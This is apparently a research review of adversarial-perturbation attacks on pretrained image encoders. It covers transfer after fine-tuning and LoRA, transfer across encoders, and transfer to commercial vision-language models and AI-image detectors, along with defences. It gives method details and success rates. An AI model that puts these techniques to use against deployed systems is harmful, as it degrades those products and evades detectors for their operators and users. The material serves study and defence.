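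To test the choice of layer, researchers divided each network into five parts and attacked one part at a time. On the downstream datasets, the earlier the part, the better the attack worked. On ImageNet itself, attacking the middle did the most damage. In a separate ResNet-50 test, they added the last three parts to the attack on the first two. Average success was 72.6% without the last three parts, about 72% when those parts had a small or moderate weight, and 62.4% when they dominated.

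This supports attacking early layers with a universal pattern and a loss that rewards large features. Zheng and colleagues instead tailored perturbations to each image and used cosine similarity, and they found early layers best only on MAE. When they ran Ban and Dong's attack on fully fine-tuned classifiers with a slightly smaller limit of 10/255, it came within a point of the original 95.3% on MAE but was weak on AugReg and DINO. Transfer evidently requires both that the weights near the input change little and that the later layers pass the disturbance on.

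Ban and Dong attribute the transfer to gradient alignment, the average cosine similarity between the pixel gradients computed from different images. If the gradients are similar across many images, a single adversarial pattern should also work on new datasets. On ResNet-101, the alignment was 0.61 for L4A and 0.002 for a standard universal attack on the classifier's output. The standard attack fooled the pretrained model on 88% of ImageNet images, compared with 37% for L4A, but it fooled the fine-tuned models on 44% of images, compared with 67% for L4A.

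The explanation doesn't fit the other attacks in the same test. Among the attacks other than L4A, the one with the lowest alignment had the highest downstream success rate, 59%. On MAE, L4A and another feature attack had similar alignment (0.139 and 0.128), but their success rates were 94% and 53%.

Longer fine-tuning made the model more vulnerable to the attack on STL10, a set of photographs in ten classes, although one might expect it to weaken the attack by moving the weights further. After 5 epochs (passes through the training data), the model classified 95.4% of clean images and 55.0% of attacked images correctly. By epoch 19, clean accuracy had risen to 97.0% and accuracy under attack had fallen to 29.0%. Stopping at epoch 5 would have lowered clean accuracy by less than two points and left the model much more robust, though it would still have misclassified nearly half of the attacked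 images.

### Success rates after adaptation and full fine-tuning

LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, multiplies its two small added matrices to get a correction to a frozen weight matrix $W$:

$$W'=W+BA$$

In a Base encoder, $W$ is 768 by 768. With a rank of 8, $B$ is 768 by 8 and $A$ is 8 by 768, so the correction has about 2% as many numbers as $W$. AdaptFormer also freezes the encoder but adds a small trained network alongside the MLP in each layer.

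Zheng and colleagues compared both methods with full fine-tuning. They tested MAE, DINO and AugReg Base encoders on ten datasets each, with a perturbation limit of 10/255. The figures are average error rates, which they report as attack success rates.

| Attack | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | AdaptFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2% | 14.2% | 16.1% |
| Universal pattern of Ban and Dong | 50.7% | 63.2% | 66.5% |
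| Euclidean distance at layer 8 | 82.5% | 85.8% | 92.5% |
| Downstream Transfer Attack | 93.1% | 95.2% | 95.3% |

All three attacks did more damage to adapted models than to fully fine-tuned ones. The difference was only 2 points for the strongest attack, which had little room to improve, but 12 to 16 points for the universal pattern. Zheng and colleagues attribute the difference to the frozen weights, which preserve more of the pretrained model's weaknesses. They also compared features directly and found that those of adapted models were closer to the pretrained model's.

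Full fine-tuning helped most against the Downstream Transfer Attack when the pretrained model was DINO. The attack's success rate was 88.1% on fully fine-tuned DINO classifiers and 94.3% on those adapted with LoRA. Much of this difference comes from the house-number classifier, where the attack succeeded on 37.1% of images after full fine-tuning, 78.0% after LoRA and 90.3% after AdaptFormer. With AugReg, full fine-tuning did not help.

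Larger encoders may be harder to attack. In a test of fully fine-tuned AugReg models on four datasets, the attack success rate was 93.1% for the Small encoder and 75.3% for Large. The published scores for Base in that test don't match its scores in the main results, so it is unclear where the decline begins.

Fully fine-tuned MAE models for other tasks were vulnerable too. The Downstream Transfer Attack cut a segmentation model's mIoU from 48.1 to 15.5 and an object detector's mean average precision from 51.5 to 35.6. The detector may have lost less because the attack altered only a 448-by-448-pixel square in the corner of each image. The universal pattern was almost as effective, cutting the scores to 17.5 and 35.7.

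In Ban and Dong's original tests, the same kind of pattern left a segmentation model with an mIoU of 39.4, although that model also used a fine-tuned MAE Base encoder and the same dataset, ADE20k. The two tests may have used different segmentation heads or different ways of fitting the pattern to larger images.

### What the success rates count

The success rates that Zheng and colleagues report include images that the classifiers already got wrong without an attack, which raises the rates most for weak classifiers. Their fully fine-tuned MAE classifier for aircraft is right on only 48.2% of clean images, so the success rate would be 51.8% with no attack. Under attack it is 99.1%, so the attack added about 47 points.

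If $e$ is the clean error rate and $a$ is the error rate under attack, the attack's success on images that the classifier originally got right is at least

$$1-\frac{1-a}{1-e}$$

The corrected success rate for the aircraft classifier is 98.1%, only a point below the published figure. Over all the fully fine-tuned models, the average falls from 93.1% to about 92%. The correction matters more for weak attacks. On DINO, whose classifiers got 11.7% of clean images wrong, the universal pattern's success rate could be as low as 13% instead of 23.0%.

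The number of classes also affects attack success rates. A classifier that guesses among ten classes is wrong 90% of the time, and one that guesses among 100 is wrong 99% of the time. The attack's success rate was 89.9% on the fully fine-tuned MAE classifier for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. The classifier was therefore doing no better than guessing, and some of its remaining correct answers may have been luck.

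Uniform random guessing would give an average error of about 96% across the ten datasets. The Downstream Transfer Attack's rates of 93% to 95% therefore mean that it reduced most of these classifiers nearly to the level of guessing, but they don't show that it can steer them towards particular wrong answers. The rates are also too close to that level to show clearly how much protection full fine-tuning gives.

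### The conflicting result

Pulfer and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned each of three Base encoders on ImageNet twice, once with LoRA and once in full. The LoRA updates had rank 8, applied only to the query and value matrices, and contained about 0.3% as many parameters as the whole encoder. They computed the attacks on the original public encoders at 40 dB and measured accuracy on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

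| Encoder | Loss | Frozen, no attack | Frozen, attacked | LoRA, attacked | Full fine-tuning, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | features | 90.5% | 0.2% | 10.4% | 92.4% |
| MAE | features | 71.5% | 6.2% | 15.6% | 87.3% |
| MSN | features | 85.8% | 9.9% | 14.0% | 84.5% |
| DINOv2 | classification | 90.5% | 4.4% | 5.0% | 92.0% |
| MAE | classification | 71.5% | 5.9% | 6.1% | 77.1% |
| MSN | classification | 85.8% | 5.1% | 6.0% | 75.7% |

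The LoRA results agree with Zheng and colleagues' finding that adapting the encoder gave little protection. An attacker who used the classification loss did almost as much damage after LoRA as before it. Full fine-tuning gave much more protection. Against attacks computed in the same way on the same public encoder, DINOv2 had 10.4% accuracy after LoRA and 92.4% after full fine-tuning.

Pulfer and colleagues don't report the fine-tuned models' accuracy on clean images, so we can't tell exactly how much damage remained. The frozen models' clean accuracy can't stand in for it, because the fully fine-tuned MAE classifier was more accurate under attack than the frozen one was on clean images. Fine-tuning must therefore have raised its clean accuracy considerably. If that accuracy was 97%, for example, the feature attack removed about 10 points and the attack on the classification loss about 20.

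The classification loss worked better against all three fully fine-tuned encoders, though only slightly for DINOv2. It also worked better when plain PGD attacks were transferred to other encoders, so in this respect a fully fine-tuned copy behaved more like a different encoder than like a frozen copy.

### What could explain the gap

MAE Base is the one encoder in both experiments, and the results for it are far apart.

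| | Zheng and colleagues | Pulfer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | 10/255 per pixel | 40 dB, with a cap of 8/255 |
| Layer attacked | 1, or four of layers 4 to 12 | 12 |
| Loss | cosine, token by token | cosine after subtracting the average |
| Steps | 3, or two rounds of 20 | 50 |
| Fine-tuning data | ten smaller datasets | ImageNet |
| Test images | the same ten datasets | Imagenette |
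| Accuracy under attack after full fine-tuning | 5.2% | 87.3% |

The way errors were counted explains very little of this conflict. Even after correction, the Downstream Transfer Attack succeeded on at least 93% of the images that the MAE classifiers had classified correctly. The choice of encoders can't be the only cause either, although DINOv2 and MSN might be more resistant than DINO and AugReg for reasons specific to those models.

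The attack budget is a strong candidate explanation, since a full 10/255 change is almost four times as large as one at 40 dB. A small change may be enough to disrupt the output of an exact copy of the encoder because the attacker can tune the change to its weights. After fine-tuning, part of the change no longer has the intended effect, so the attacker may need a larger one. Pulfer and colleagues allowed a larger change, at 32 dB, when they tested transfer between encoders, but not when they tested fine-tuned models.

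The attacked layer probably matters too. Pulfer and colleagues attacked the last layer, which was the best choice for their frozen DINOv2 but is a doubtful one for a fine-tuned MAE. The other experiment gives a rough estimate of how much a poor choice of layer lowers the success rate at a fixed budget. On fully fine-tuned MAE classifiers, the Downstream Transfer Attack succeeded on 89.9% of CIFAR-10 images and 89.5% of STL10 images, while the Euclidean attack on layer 8 succeeded on 33.1% and 65.8%.

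Part of that loss comes from the Euclidean measure, so the choice of layer doesn't account for all of it. The poorly targeted attack also still cut accuracy to 34% on STL10, which, like Imagenette, has ten classes of ordinary photographs. Targeting the wrong layer is therefore unlikely to explain an accuracy of 87.3% by itself, unless layer 12 is a much worse target than layer 8.

ImageNet fine-tuning may also change the encoder more than training on a small dataset does. A single pass over its 1.28 million images takes about 1,250 updates at a batch size of 1,024. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports that fine-tuned copies of a language model kept layer 5 features extremely similar to the original's for up to 800 updates. If image encoders behave similarly, the attacker's copy of the encoder would still be nearly accurate after a short fine-tuning run but might not be after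 a long one. Ban and Dong's STL10 result is a reason for caution, because the attack became more effective as training went on.

The test images could also contribute. Imagenette's classes are easy to tell apart, so a classifier may still recognise them when its features are somewhat damaged. Many datasets in the other experiment require finer distinctions, such as between car models or bird species. On fully fine-tuned DINO, the Downstream Transfer Attack fooled the car and bird classifiers on more than 97% of images, compared with 74.8% for CIFAR-10 and 37.1% for house numbers.

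The combination of perturbation budget and target layer seems the most likely reason the two results differ, followed by the amount of fine-tuning. Developers can't safely use either result to predict what would happen under the other's conditions. Full fine-tuning may defeat a small perturbation aimed at the last layer but fail against a larger one aimed at a layer near the input.

More recent work has not resolved the conflict. Two 2026 papers, *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* and *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders*, include attacks that remain effective after fine-tuning in their threat models, but neither compares budgets and layers in a way that would explain the difference. *SW-ProxyCE* (2026) studies the same risk in encoders for brain recordings (EEG) and treats a public encoder as a weakness shared by all the private models adapted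 from it.

*VEAttack* (2025) indirectly supports the view that heavy fine-tuning limits transfer. Attacks computed on the image encoders of two vision-language models, mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL, rarely worked on other models, even with perturbations of up to 16/255. These encoders' features formed separate clusters, which the paper attributes to substantial adaptation or fine-tuning. However, the attacks used the adapted encoders instead of the public originals, and the encoders also differed in size, so fine-tuning may not be the cause.

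### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers could resolve most of the conflict by building four classifiers from a single MAE Base encoder: one with frozen weights, one adapted with LoRA, one fully fine-tuned on all of ImageNet, and one fully fine-tuned on a small part of ImageNet. Testing all four on the same Imagenette photographs would rule out the test images as the cause of any difference between them.

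The attacks would all use token-by-token cosine similarity as the loss, at layers 1 and 12, with budgets of 40 dB and 10/255 for each layer. The researchers would tune the step size for each layer on the public encoder, count only images that a classifier labels correctly when clean, and use random noise at both budgets as a control. The classifier fine-tuned on all of ImageNet would be the most informative.

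| Main cause of the conflict | Expected result on the classifier fine-tuned on all of ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Budget | both layers work at 10/255 and neither works at 40 dB |
| Layer | layer 1 works at both budgets and layer 12 at neither |
| Budget and layer together | only layer 1 at 10/255 works |
| Amount of fine-tuning | nothing works, though some attacks work on the classifier fine-tuned on a small part |

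If all four attacks worked, the cause would have to be the loss or some other detail of the original attacks. If none worked on either fully fine-tuned classifier, the type of images would be the most likely cause, and the researchers could repeat the test with aircraft or birds. They could also repeat it with DINOv2, which might remain vulnerable at a different layer than MAE.

Pulfer and colleagues have published their code, so anyone could start with a smaller test by running the same last-layer attack on the fully fine-tuned MAE classifier, with the perturbation limit raised to 10/255 and the step size increased to match. If accuracy fell from 87.3% to near zero, the difference in limits alone would explain most of the gap.

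## How attacks carry over to models built on a different encoder

An attacker who doesn't know which encoder a product uses has to compute the perturbation on a different one and hope it transfers. Published results range from severe damage to almost none. In 2024, Hu and colleagues used two public CLIP encoders to damage more than 20 models, many of which used a CLIP encoder with a different design. In 2025, Pulfer and colleagues tested 18 self-supervised encoders against one another and found that attacks seldom transferred.

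### From two CLIP encoders to more than 20 models

The 2024 attack, PRM, used every layer of either CLIP's Base vision transformer or its ConvNeXt-Large, with perturbations limited to 8/255. It was tested on 11 open-vocabulary segmentation models (some in several sizes), six object detectors, and three captioning systems, two of which also answer questions.

When the vision transformer was the surrogate, segmentation models built on the same Base design usually kept only 8% to 22% of their clean mIoU on Pascal Context. Models built on a different CLIP encoder kept 17% to 44%. The different design reduced the damage, but these models still lost more than half of their clean mIoU.

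The object detectors can find 48 classes that had labelled boxes in their training data and 17 that did not. The scores in the next table are average precision, where a box counts as correct if its intersection over union with the true box is at least 50%.

| Detector | Labelled classes: clean | ViT-Base surrogate | ConvNeXt surrogate | New classes: clean | ViT-Base surrogate | ConvNeXt surrogate |
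|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detic | 51.1 | 20.1 | 15.4 | 27.8 | 5.2 | 3.9 |
| OV-DETR | 55.7 | 21.6 | 17.1 | 30.0 | 5.9 | 4.7 |
| CORA | 36.8 | 7.1 | 3.4 | 35.5 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| CoDet | 52.5 | 21.0 | 15.6 | 30.6 | 5.7 | 3.7 |
| OC-OVD | 56.6 | 21.2 | 16.0 | 40.4 | 8.9 | 5.9 |
| VL-PLM | 56.4 | 23.0 | 22.0 | 34.1 | 9.5 | 8.9 |

On average, the ConvNeXt attack left the detectors with a little under 30% of their clean score on labelled classes and 14% on new ones. Hu and colleagues expected this difference, because a detector relies more on CLIP for classes without labelled boxes.

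ConvNeXt was the better surrogate in all 12 comparisons, even though the paper lists the Base vision transformer as the encoder of every detector except CORA. That label may describe only the CLIP model a detector borrows from. The standard version of Detic, for example, takes vectors for class names from CLIP's text encoder but processes the image with a separate network. If the others work similarly, these attacks transferred to image networks that differ more from the surrogates than the labels suggest.

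Captioning and question answering gave more mixed results. OpenFlamingo and LLaVA both join an image encoder to a language model.

| Target and its CLIP encoder | Measure | Clean | ViT-Base surrogate | ConvNeXt surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CapDec, ResNet-50×4 | caption score (CIDEr) | 92.4 | 40.6 | 29.7 |
| OpenFlamingo, ViT-Large | caption score (CIDEr) | 87.3 | 45.3 | 63.5 |
| LLaVA, ViT-Large | caption score (CIDEr) | 106.9 | 57.0 | 84.7 |
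| OpenFlamingo, ViT-Large | question-answering accuracy | 31.9% | 20.8% | 26.6% |
| LLaVA, ViT-Large | question-answering accuracy | 54.1% | 37.6% | 50.2% |

None of these systems has the same encoder as either surrogate. Architecture still mattered, since the convolutional surrogate did more damage to the convolutional target and the vision transformer did more to the other two. Under the stronger attack, OpenFlamingo and LLaVA kept an average of 67% of their question-answering accuracy but 53% of their caption score. With ConvNeXt as surrogate, they kept 88% of their question-answering accuracy. Because these systems can sometimes guess answers without the image, the drop in accuracy probably understates how much visual information the attack destroyed.

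The targets also tended to make the same mistake. In one example, most of them reported a person who was not in the picture, whatever their task. When LLaVA captioned the perturbation alone, its description seemed to match what the attack had added to the scene. The perturbation may contain patterns that many CLIP models interpret the same way. However, people are the most common class in the detectors' training photographs, so a detector disrupted by an attack might report a person anyway.

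### Pretraining makes some surrogates better than others

Hu and colleagues then ran PRM on encoders with the same architectures but different pretraining. Some were pretrained on LAION, a large public collection of image–text pairs, others on labeled ImageNet images, and one ConvNeXt on LAION and then on labeled ImageNet images. The scores are mIoU on COCO-Stuff.

| Surrogate and its training | CAT-Seg, ViT-Base | CAT-Seg, ViT-Large | SED, ConvNeXt-Large | FC-CLIP, ResNet-50×64 | FC-CLIP, ConvNeXt-Large |
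|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 46.2 | 50.4 | 49.6 | 60.5 | 63.2 |
| ViT-Base, image–text pairs | 4.2 | 22.4 | 22.5 | 30.9 | 34.4 |
| ViT-Base, labels | 24.4 | 36.9 | 35.5 | 49.6 | 52.4 |
| ConvNeXt-Large, image–text pairs | 23.3 | 32.1 | 5.7 | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| ConvNeXt-Large, labels | 35.7 | 42.8 | 29.3 | 31.9 | 40.4 |
| ConvNeXt-Large, pairs then labels | 21.3 | 28.7 | 5.1 | 8.5 | 1.6 |

Surrogates trained on image–text pairs did more damage than those trained on labels in every comparison, by 11 to 40 points for ConvNeXt and 13 to 20 for the vision transformer. The label-trained surrogates may have done worse only because every target was built on CLIP. The amount of training data could also matter, since LAION is far larger than ImageNet.

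The ConvNeXt trained on image-text pairs and then fine-tuned on ImageNet labels was about as good a surrogate as the one trained only on pairs. Its attacks did slightly more damage to CAT-Seg and SED and slightly less to FC-CLIP. Fine-tuning therefore preserved most of the weaknesses that this encoder shared with other CLIP models, at least for an attack on all layers at 8/255.

### Rare transfer among self-supervised encoders

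Pulfer and colleagues tested seven families of self-supervised vision transformers, including DINO, DINOv2, MAE and MSN, in sizes from Small to Giant. They attached classification and segmentation heads to each encoder. They then computed attacks on one encoder at 40 dB and tested the images on the others. To compare results between tasks, they calculated a relative efficiency:

$$\eta=100\times\frac{P_{\mathrm{feature}}-P_{\mathrm{clean}}}{P_{\mathrm{output}}-P_{\mathrm{clean}}}$$

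$P$ is the model's performance on clean images, under an output-level attack or under a feature attack. Suppose clean accuracy is 90%, an output-level attack cuts it to 10%, and a feature attack cuts it to 50%. The feature attack then has a relative efficiency of 50%.

Both feature attacks and output-level attacks occasionally transferred, most often to DINO and MSN, but the researchers found no clear reason for this. Transfer was more likely between two sizes of the same model family, but even then it was unreliable.

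Attacks rarely transferred between the 18 encoders, even though all of them are vision transformers with patches of 14 or 16 pixels, and all except the DINOv2 models learned from ImageNet. This is a problem for any explanation of transfer based on shared architecture or data.

However, the attacks were much weaker than PRM. At 40 dB, they changed the image by only about a third as much as PRM's limit allows. PRM also ran for 250 steps instead of 50 and randomly resized the image during the attack. Hu and colleagues' ConvNeXt results show how much resizing affects transfer.

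| Target and its encoder | Clean mIoU | PRM with resizing | PRM without resizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FC-CLIP, ConvNeXt-Large | 63.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| FC-CLIP, ResNet-50×64 | 60.5 | 7.1 | 41.8 |
| SED, ConvNeXt-Large | 49.6 | 5.7 | 35.4 |
| CAT-Seg, ViT-Base | 46.2 | 23.3 | 40.8 |
| CAT-Seg, ViT-Large | 50.4 | 32.1 | 47.7 |

Against FC-CLIP with a frozen ConvNeXt-Large encoder, the attack worked perfectly without resizing. Against the other targets, including two not listed here, leaving out resizing reduced the damage to between 15% and 56% of what the attack did with it. A researcher who skipped this step could have concluded that attacks on CLIP rarely transfer between encoders.

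In the tests with iBOT at 32 dB, stronger attacks also transferred better among the self-supervised encoders. The finding that transfer is rare therefore applies to small perturbations made with plain PGD. A fairer comparison would run PRM with resizing at 8/255 on all 18 encoders. If transfer is still rare in that test, CLIP models probably share more weaknesses with one another than these encoders do.

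### Changing the image or changing the features

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* offers a more general theory. It distinguishes data-space attacks, which change the input, from representation-space attacks, which add a perturbation directly to a model's internal features. It argues that changes to the input can transfer between models, but direct changes to features transfer only if the models' representations are geometrically aligned, so that the same direction has much the same effect in both.

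The proof uses two networks that always give the same answer. The first turns an input $x$ into features $\phi(x)$ and combines them with weights $w$, so its output is $f(x)=w\cdot\phi(x)$. Kernel regression, a standard method of fitting curves to data, has the same form, so the proof covers it too. The second network describes the same features in different coordinates. An invertible matrix $Q$ changes the coordinates, and the weights change to compensate:

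$$\tilde f(x)=(Q^\top w)\cdot(Q^{-1}\phi(x))=w\cdot\phi(x)=f(x)$$

If an attacker changes the input, both outputs change by the same amount, because the networks compute the same function. If the attacker instead adds a vector $d$ to the features, the first output changes by $w\cdot d$ and the second by $w\cdot Qd$, which can be very different. For example, if $w=(1,0)$ and $Q$ rotates vectors by 90 degrees, adding $d=(1,0)$ raises the first network's output by 1 but leaves the second's unchanged.

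In high dimensions, a random rotation almost always ruins the attack. If the attacker chooses the best $d$ of a given length for the first network, the share of its effect that survives in the second is the cosine of the angle between $w$ and $Qw$. With $H$ features, this share averages zero, and its typical size is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

For the 768 numbers in a Base encoder's token, that is about 3%, and half the time the effect goes in the wrong direction.

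The researchers then trained ten ResNet18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random starting point. They chose 20 images from one class and looked for a single perturbation that would make the classifiers assign all 20 to one other class. They computed it on one, three, five or seven of the classifiers and tested it on the rest. They did this for perturbations to the image and to the features at layer 1, 5, 7 or 9.

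Image perturbations worked almost as well on new classifiers as on those they were made for. Feature perturbations rarely worked on new classifiers, even though they worked on the original ones. Using more classifiers or allowing a larger change did not help. Layer 1 gave the best transfer of the four layers, perhaps because the networks' features have diverged least there.

The classifier experiment supports the distinction but provides little evidence about faint perturbations. Its perturbation limits ranged from 0.25 to 1.0. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, even the smallest limit allowed a change of 64 grey levels, eight times the limit for PRM. The same numerical limit can also mean a large change at one layer and a small one at another, so the comparison between layers is only approximate.

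Language models showed a similar pattern. Vectors inserted directly into one model mostly failed in independently trained models but worked in fine-tuned copies. The average cosine similarity of features was above 0.9 between copies and below 0.05 between independent models. CKA was a less reliable guide, with some independent pairs scoring as high as 0.99. This fits the theory, since CKA ignores rotations.

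### Feature attacks still change the image

PRM, ATCS and the attacks on self-supervised encoders all count as data-space attacks in this theory because they change only the pixels, even though they use features to compute the loss. The theory's argument that direct changes to features should fail therefore doesn't apply to them.

In fact, if $Q$ is a rotation, PRM would produce the same perturbation from either network in the proof. Rotating a clean token and its attacked version together leaves the angle between them unchanged:

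$$\cos(Q^{-1}f,\,Q^{-1}f')=\cos(f,f')$$

The loss has the same value and the same gradient with respect to the pixels in both networks, so a perfect PRM attack on one would also be perfect on the other, even if their features had a cosine similarity of zero.

A feature attack built on one encoder can fail on another because the two respond to different details of an image. To transfer, the attack must use changes that both encoders are sensitive to. Suppose two encoders produce identical features for ordinary photographs, but a faint pattern of pixels moves the features of one by 3 and those of the other by only 0.1. An attack that uses this pattern against the more sensitive encoder will fail on the other, even though comparing their features on clean photographs would show perfect alignment.

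Alignment of features might still matter for targeted attacks. An untargeted attack succeeds if it destroys enough information for the head to fail, and moving the features in any of many directions can do that. A targeted attack has to move the product's features in a particular direction to get the chosen answer, and that direction may differ from the one in the surrogate.

### Detectors of synthetic images

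In *Backbone is All You Need*, Musso, Battocchio and colleagues (2026) tested whether attacks transfer between encoders, using detectors that distinguish photographs from AI-generated images. Each detector had a small trained head on a frozen encoder, which was CLIP, DINOv2 or Swin (a vision transformer that computes attention within small windows of the image).

The attack assumes the attacker knows the detector's encoder but not its head. The attacker trains a substitute head on real and generated images. This head learns to place each image's features near CLIP's text vector for the sentence that correctly states whether the image is real or fake. The attacker then takes 14 PGD steps, with a perturbation limit of 8/255, to move the image's features away from the correct sentence and towards the wrong one.

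The first comparison used the detector's own encoder. The success rates count only images that the detector had judged correctly before the attack.

| Attack | CLIP | Swin | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with full access to the detector | 100% | 100% | 62% |
| Attack with a substitute head | 100% | 99% | 56% |
| Cosine similarity of encoder features, no head | 50% | 51% | 28% |

Training a substitute head roughly doubled the success of the simple feature attack. The signs that an image is synthetic may make up only a small part of an encoder's features, so an attack that disturbs all the features could leave many of those signs intact.

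When Musso and colleagues tested the images on detectors with other encoders, attacks between CLIP and Swin succeeded about 56% of the time. Attacks from either on the DINOv2 detector succeeded only 8% to 10% of the time, yet attacks computed on DINOv2 fooled the CLIP detector on 31% of images and the Swin detector on 28%.

The proposed reason for DINOv2's resistance is that its training produces stable features and a smoother loss, which gives an attacker weaker gradients to follow. But much smaller perturbations ruined the classifiers that Pulfer and colleagues built on DINOv2, so it is not resistant in general. The attack's failure on 38% of images is also unusual, given that the attacker had full access to an undefended network. More attack steps might have raised the success rate, or the resistance may be specific to detecting synthetic images.

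### How much alignment can explain

Attacks transferred from DINOv2 to other encoders succeed about three times as often as attacks transferred to it. The alignment measures, CKA and cosine similarity, cannot explain this difference because they give the same value whichever encoder comes first. Part of it arises because the DINOv2 detector is hard to fool with any attack. To adjust for this, each success rate can be divided by that of the substitute-head attack on the target's own encoder. The adjusted rates are 28% to 31% for attacks from DINOv2 and 14% to 18% for attacks on it, so a roughly twofold gap remains unexplained.

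Musso and colleagues suggest that attacks transfer between CLIP and Swin because the two models have similar pretraining objectives, but they did not measure how similar the features were. They also describe Swin as often trained with supervision and CLIP as trained to align images with language, and these objectives are not obviously similar.

A comparison of four surrogates on one target more clearly supports some form of alignment. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) attacks LLaVA, which uses CLIP's Large vision transformer. The method finds the parts of the image that match a caption, allows larger changes there, and pushes the features away from their clean values and from the caption. A separate model then judges whether LLaVA's new caption could describe the original image, and several CLIP models score how well each caption fits the image.

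| Surrogate | Attack success on LLaVA | Average caption–image similarity |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 0.315 |
| CLIP ViT-Large, LLaVA's own encoder | 55.4% | 0.297 |
| CLIP ViT-Base | 36.6% | 0.310 |
| SigLIP | 34.2% | 0.312 |
| DINOv2 Base | 19.6% | 0.316 |

The attack succeeded less often the more the surrogate's training differed from that of LLaVA's encoder, in line with the results for PRM. With DINOv2 as surrogate, LLaVA's captions matched the images as well as they did without an attack. The 19.6% may therefore consist mostly of captions the judge would have rejected anyway. Zhang and colleagues do not report how often the judge rejected captions of unattacked images.

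They also tested whether models rely on the same parts of an image by comparing the most important fifth of each model's patches. The intersection over union between LLaVA and its own encoder was 0.112, almost the same as the roughly 0.111 expected from two random selections. The encoder was still the best surrogate for LLaVA, so transfer evidently does not require two models to agree on which patches matter.

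The 18 self-supervised encoders form 306 surrogate-target pairs, which would be a good set for testing which kind of alignment matters. For each pair, researchers could measure how similar the two encoders' features are on clean photographs and how similarly the encoders respond to the same small pixel changes. If transfer depends on sensitivity to the same changes, the second measurement should predict it better. Researchers could also record how easily each target fails under an attack on its own encoder, which would help explain uneven results like those for DINOv2.

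### Transfer to commercial models

The encoders in commercial vision-language models are private, so only the companies that make them can take these measurements. An attacker can only submit images and look at the answers. Zhang and colleagues tested three commercial models this way. They computed each perturbation on three CLIP encoders at once, randomly changing the image during the attack.

| Target | Attack on feature distance | Attack guided by a caption |
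|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.7% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36.9% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.3% | 81.7% |

These rates show that public CLIP encoders can be useful surrogates for commercial models whose encoders are unknown. But without the extra surrogates and random changes, the caption-guided attack succeeded at most about 20% of the time on GPT-4o and Gemini, even with twice the perturbation limit.

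The comparison somewhat favours the caption-guided attack. Its limit of 8/255 is an average over the image, so a pixel with twice the average importance can change by about 14 grey levels. The judge's rejection rate for clean captions is also missing, so some of the reported successes may be ordinary captioning errors.

The captioning results also don't measure how often the same images would cause errors in a task with one correct answer. In a separate test on classification, the caption-guided attack raised GPT-4o's error rate from 2.2% to 32.0%. On questions about text in images, the rate rose from 19.4% to 43.0%. Both increases are much smaller than one might expect from the captioning figure, although different attack settings may explain part of the gap.

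It is also unclear which layers are best to attack when the target is a commercial model. The caption-guided attack uses only the surrogates' final features, and the tests of PRAF-Attack on GPT-5.4 did not compare layers one at a time. Running PRM on the same three CLIP encoders, first on all layers and then on each layer separately, would show whether the advantage of attacking many layers extends to encoders the attacker has never seen. The results would apply only to the versions tested, since a company can change the encoder or add a defence without announcing it.

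## What reduces the risk for those who reuse pretrained models

Developers can lower the risk by starting from a more robust encoder, changing how they fine-tune it, adding secret components or processing each image before it reaches the encoder. Researchers have tested all these defences, but mostly against attackers who compute the perturbation on the undefended public encoder. An attacker who knows about the defence can compute the perturbation on a copy or approximation of the defended product, which usually makes the attack stronger.

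### Adversarially pretrained encoders

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the training images at every step and trains the model to answer correctly anyway:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\right]$$

The inner maximisation is an attack, usually PGD, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the attacked images. Each update requires several extra passes through the network, so training a large encoder this way takes a lot of compute. But once someone releases a robust encoder, other developers can reuse it.

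Zheng and colleagues attacked classifiers fine-tuned from a public encoder of this kind, XCiT-Base, a vision transformer that other researchers had adversarially pretrained on ImageNet with a perturbation limit of 8/255. The success rates stayed below 30% after full fine-tuning and below 45% after LoRA, while their own attack had averaged 93% and 95% on ordinary encoders. LoRA again left the classifiers more vulnerable, by almost 10 points, although their clean accuracy was similar.

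The attacker in this test had the same robust encoder that the developer started from, so the defence did not depend on secrecy. The success rates also count inputs that the classifiers got wrong without an attack, so the attack did less damage than the figures suggest. Zheng and colleagues give no clean accuracy for these classifiers, so any loss of accuracy from the defence is unknown. They also did not attack an ordinarily pretrained XCiT, so the different architecture may explain part of the improvement.

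### Adversarial fine-tuning

A developer can instead start from an ordinary encoder and use adversarial training during fine-tuning. Zheng and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with two kinds of attacked images, those with Ban and Dong's universal pattern and those with perturbations that the Downstream Transfer Attack computed for each image. They limited the perturbations to 4/255 in training and 10/255 in testing. The table compares the resulting accuracy with that of ordinary full fine-tuning.

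| Encoder | Fine-tuned against | Clean | Per-image attack | Universal pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugReg | nothing | 98.6% | 8.1% | 80.3% |
| AugReg | universal pattern | 97.7% | 26.3% | 97.9% |
| AugReg | per-image attack | 90.5% | 87.8% | 90.5% |
| DINO | nothing | 98.8% | 25.2% | 91.6% |
| DINO | universal pattern | 98.3% | 24.4% | 98.4% |
| DINO | per-image attack | 89.1% | 88.1% | 89.7% |
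| MAE | nothing | 98.2% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| MAE | universal pattern | 96.5% | 96.3% | 97.1% |
| MAE | per-image attack | 96.4% | 94.5% | 93.8% |

Training against the universal pattern gave DINO no protection from the per-image attack and gave AugReg only a little. A model can probably learn to ignore one fixed pattern without becoming less sensitive to others. Training against the per-image attack protected all three encoders from both attacks, but AugReg and DINO then made seven to nine times as many errors on clean images.

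MAE was the exception. Training against either attack protected it from both and lowered its score by less than two points, possibly because both attacks usually disturb layer 1 of MAE. On AugReg and DINO, the per-image attack usually has to disturb later layers, which training against a layer 1 pattern may not protect.

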